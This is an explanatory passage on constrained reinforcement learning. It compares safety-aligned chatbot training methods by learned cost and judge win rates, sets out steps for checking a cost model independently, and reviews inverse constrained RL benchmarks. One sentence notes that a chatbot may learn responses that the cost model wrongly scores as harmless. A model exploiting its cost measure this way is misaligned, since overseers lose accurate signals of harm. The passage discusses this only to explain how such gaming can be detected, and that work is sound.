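| Method | Learned reward | Learned cost | Win rate: helpful | Win rate: harmless |
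|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.78 | −0.57 | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 1.31 | 1.10 | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL | 4.22 | −3.03 | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Safe RLHF and PbCRL had almost the same learned cost, but the judge rated PbCRL's responses harmless noticeably more often. The ratings may reflect a difference that the cost model did not capture, or the gap may be partly noise, which can't be ruled out because the results have no error margins. PPO's learned cost was also below 0, so if it was trained on helpfulness alone, a cost limit of 0 was not binding.

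An independent check works only if the measure played no part in training. The chatbot has had many chances to find responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, so scoring its final responses with the same model would repeat the mistake. A designer can take these steps:

1. Set aside prompts that neither the chatbot nor the cost model has trained on.
2. Collect responses from the final chatbot, because labels on older responses may miss its new faults.
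3. Have people label a random sample as acceptable or harmful, without seeing the learned scores.
4. Compare the labelled share of harmful responses with the share that the cost model predicts.

A judge model lets the designer check far more responses, but it also makes errors, so the designer should compare its verdicts with the human labels too.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes the only evidence of a constraint is how experts behave. Drivers keep a greater distance in bad weather without being able to state the rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that first plans the most direct route across a grid. The expert never goes that way, so the agent marks part of the route as forbidden and plans again. It repeats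 this until its path matches the expert's.

Demonstrations alone cannot identify the constraints, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. For example, an expert may avoid a street because it is forbidden or because it is slow. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

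The result can be scored only if the true constraint is known. Human drivers therefore can't serve as the experts, because nobody knows exactly which rules they follow. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a known constraint to each environment and trains expert agents with PPO-Lagrangian to obey it. The learner receives only the expert episodes without violations. In Blocked Half-Cheetah, for example, the robot earns reward for distance travelled and can run backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden boundary lies 3 units behind the starting area.

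The target constraint thus has two versions, a hidden one for scoring and a set of demonstrations for learning. The benchmark reports the violation rate, which is the share of test episodes that break the hidden constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward earned before any violation. These are the results for four methods in three environments, with the violation rate in brackets:

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
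|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 3,480 (0%) | 28 (0%) | 578 (42%) |
| BC2L | 870 (47%) | 49 (0%) | 141 (84%) |
| MECL | 3,020 (40%) | 127 (19%) | 64 (88%) |
| VICRL | 3,810 (0%) | 93 (7%) | 191 (59%) |

GACL turns the inferred constraint into a penalty on the reward, and BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's. MECL looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. VICRL, the paper's own method, learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one. It did best in Half-Cheetah, but no method was reliable in Swimmer. GACL never violated the constraint in Walker but earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward, perhaps because the constraint it inferred was too strict.

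Adding random actions to the expert demonstrations, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations, made the learners break the hidden rule more often. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

Both scores measure the learner's behaviour, not the rule it inferred. Suppose a robot wrongly concludes that the left half of a room is forbidden because the experts never had a reason to go there. As long as all the rewards are on the right, the robot still gets a perfect score. A designer can expose the mistake by keeping the inferred constraint, moving the rewards to the left and training a new policy. The inferred rule is too strict if the new policy stays away from safe areas that now contain reward, and too loose if the policy crosses the hidden boundary.
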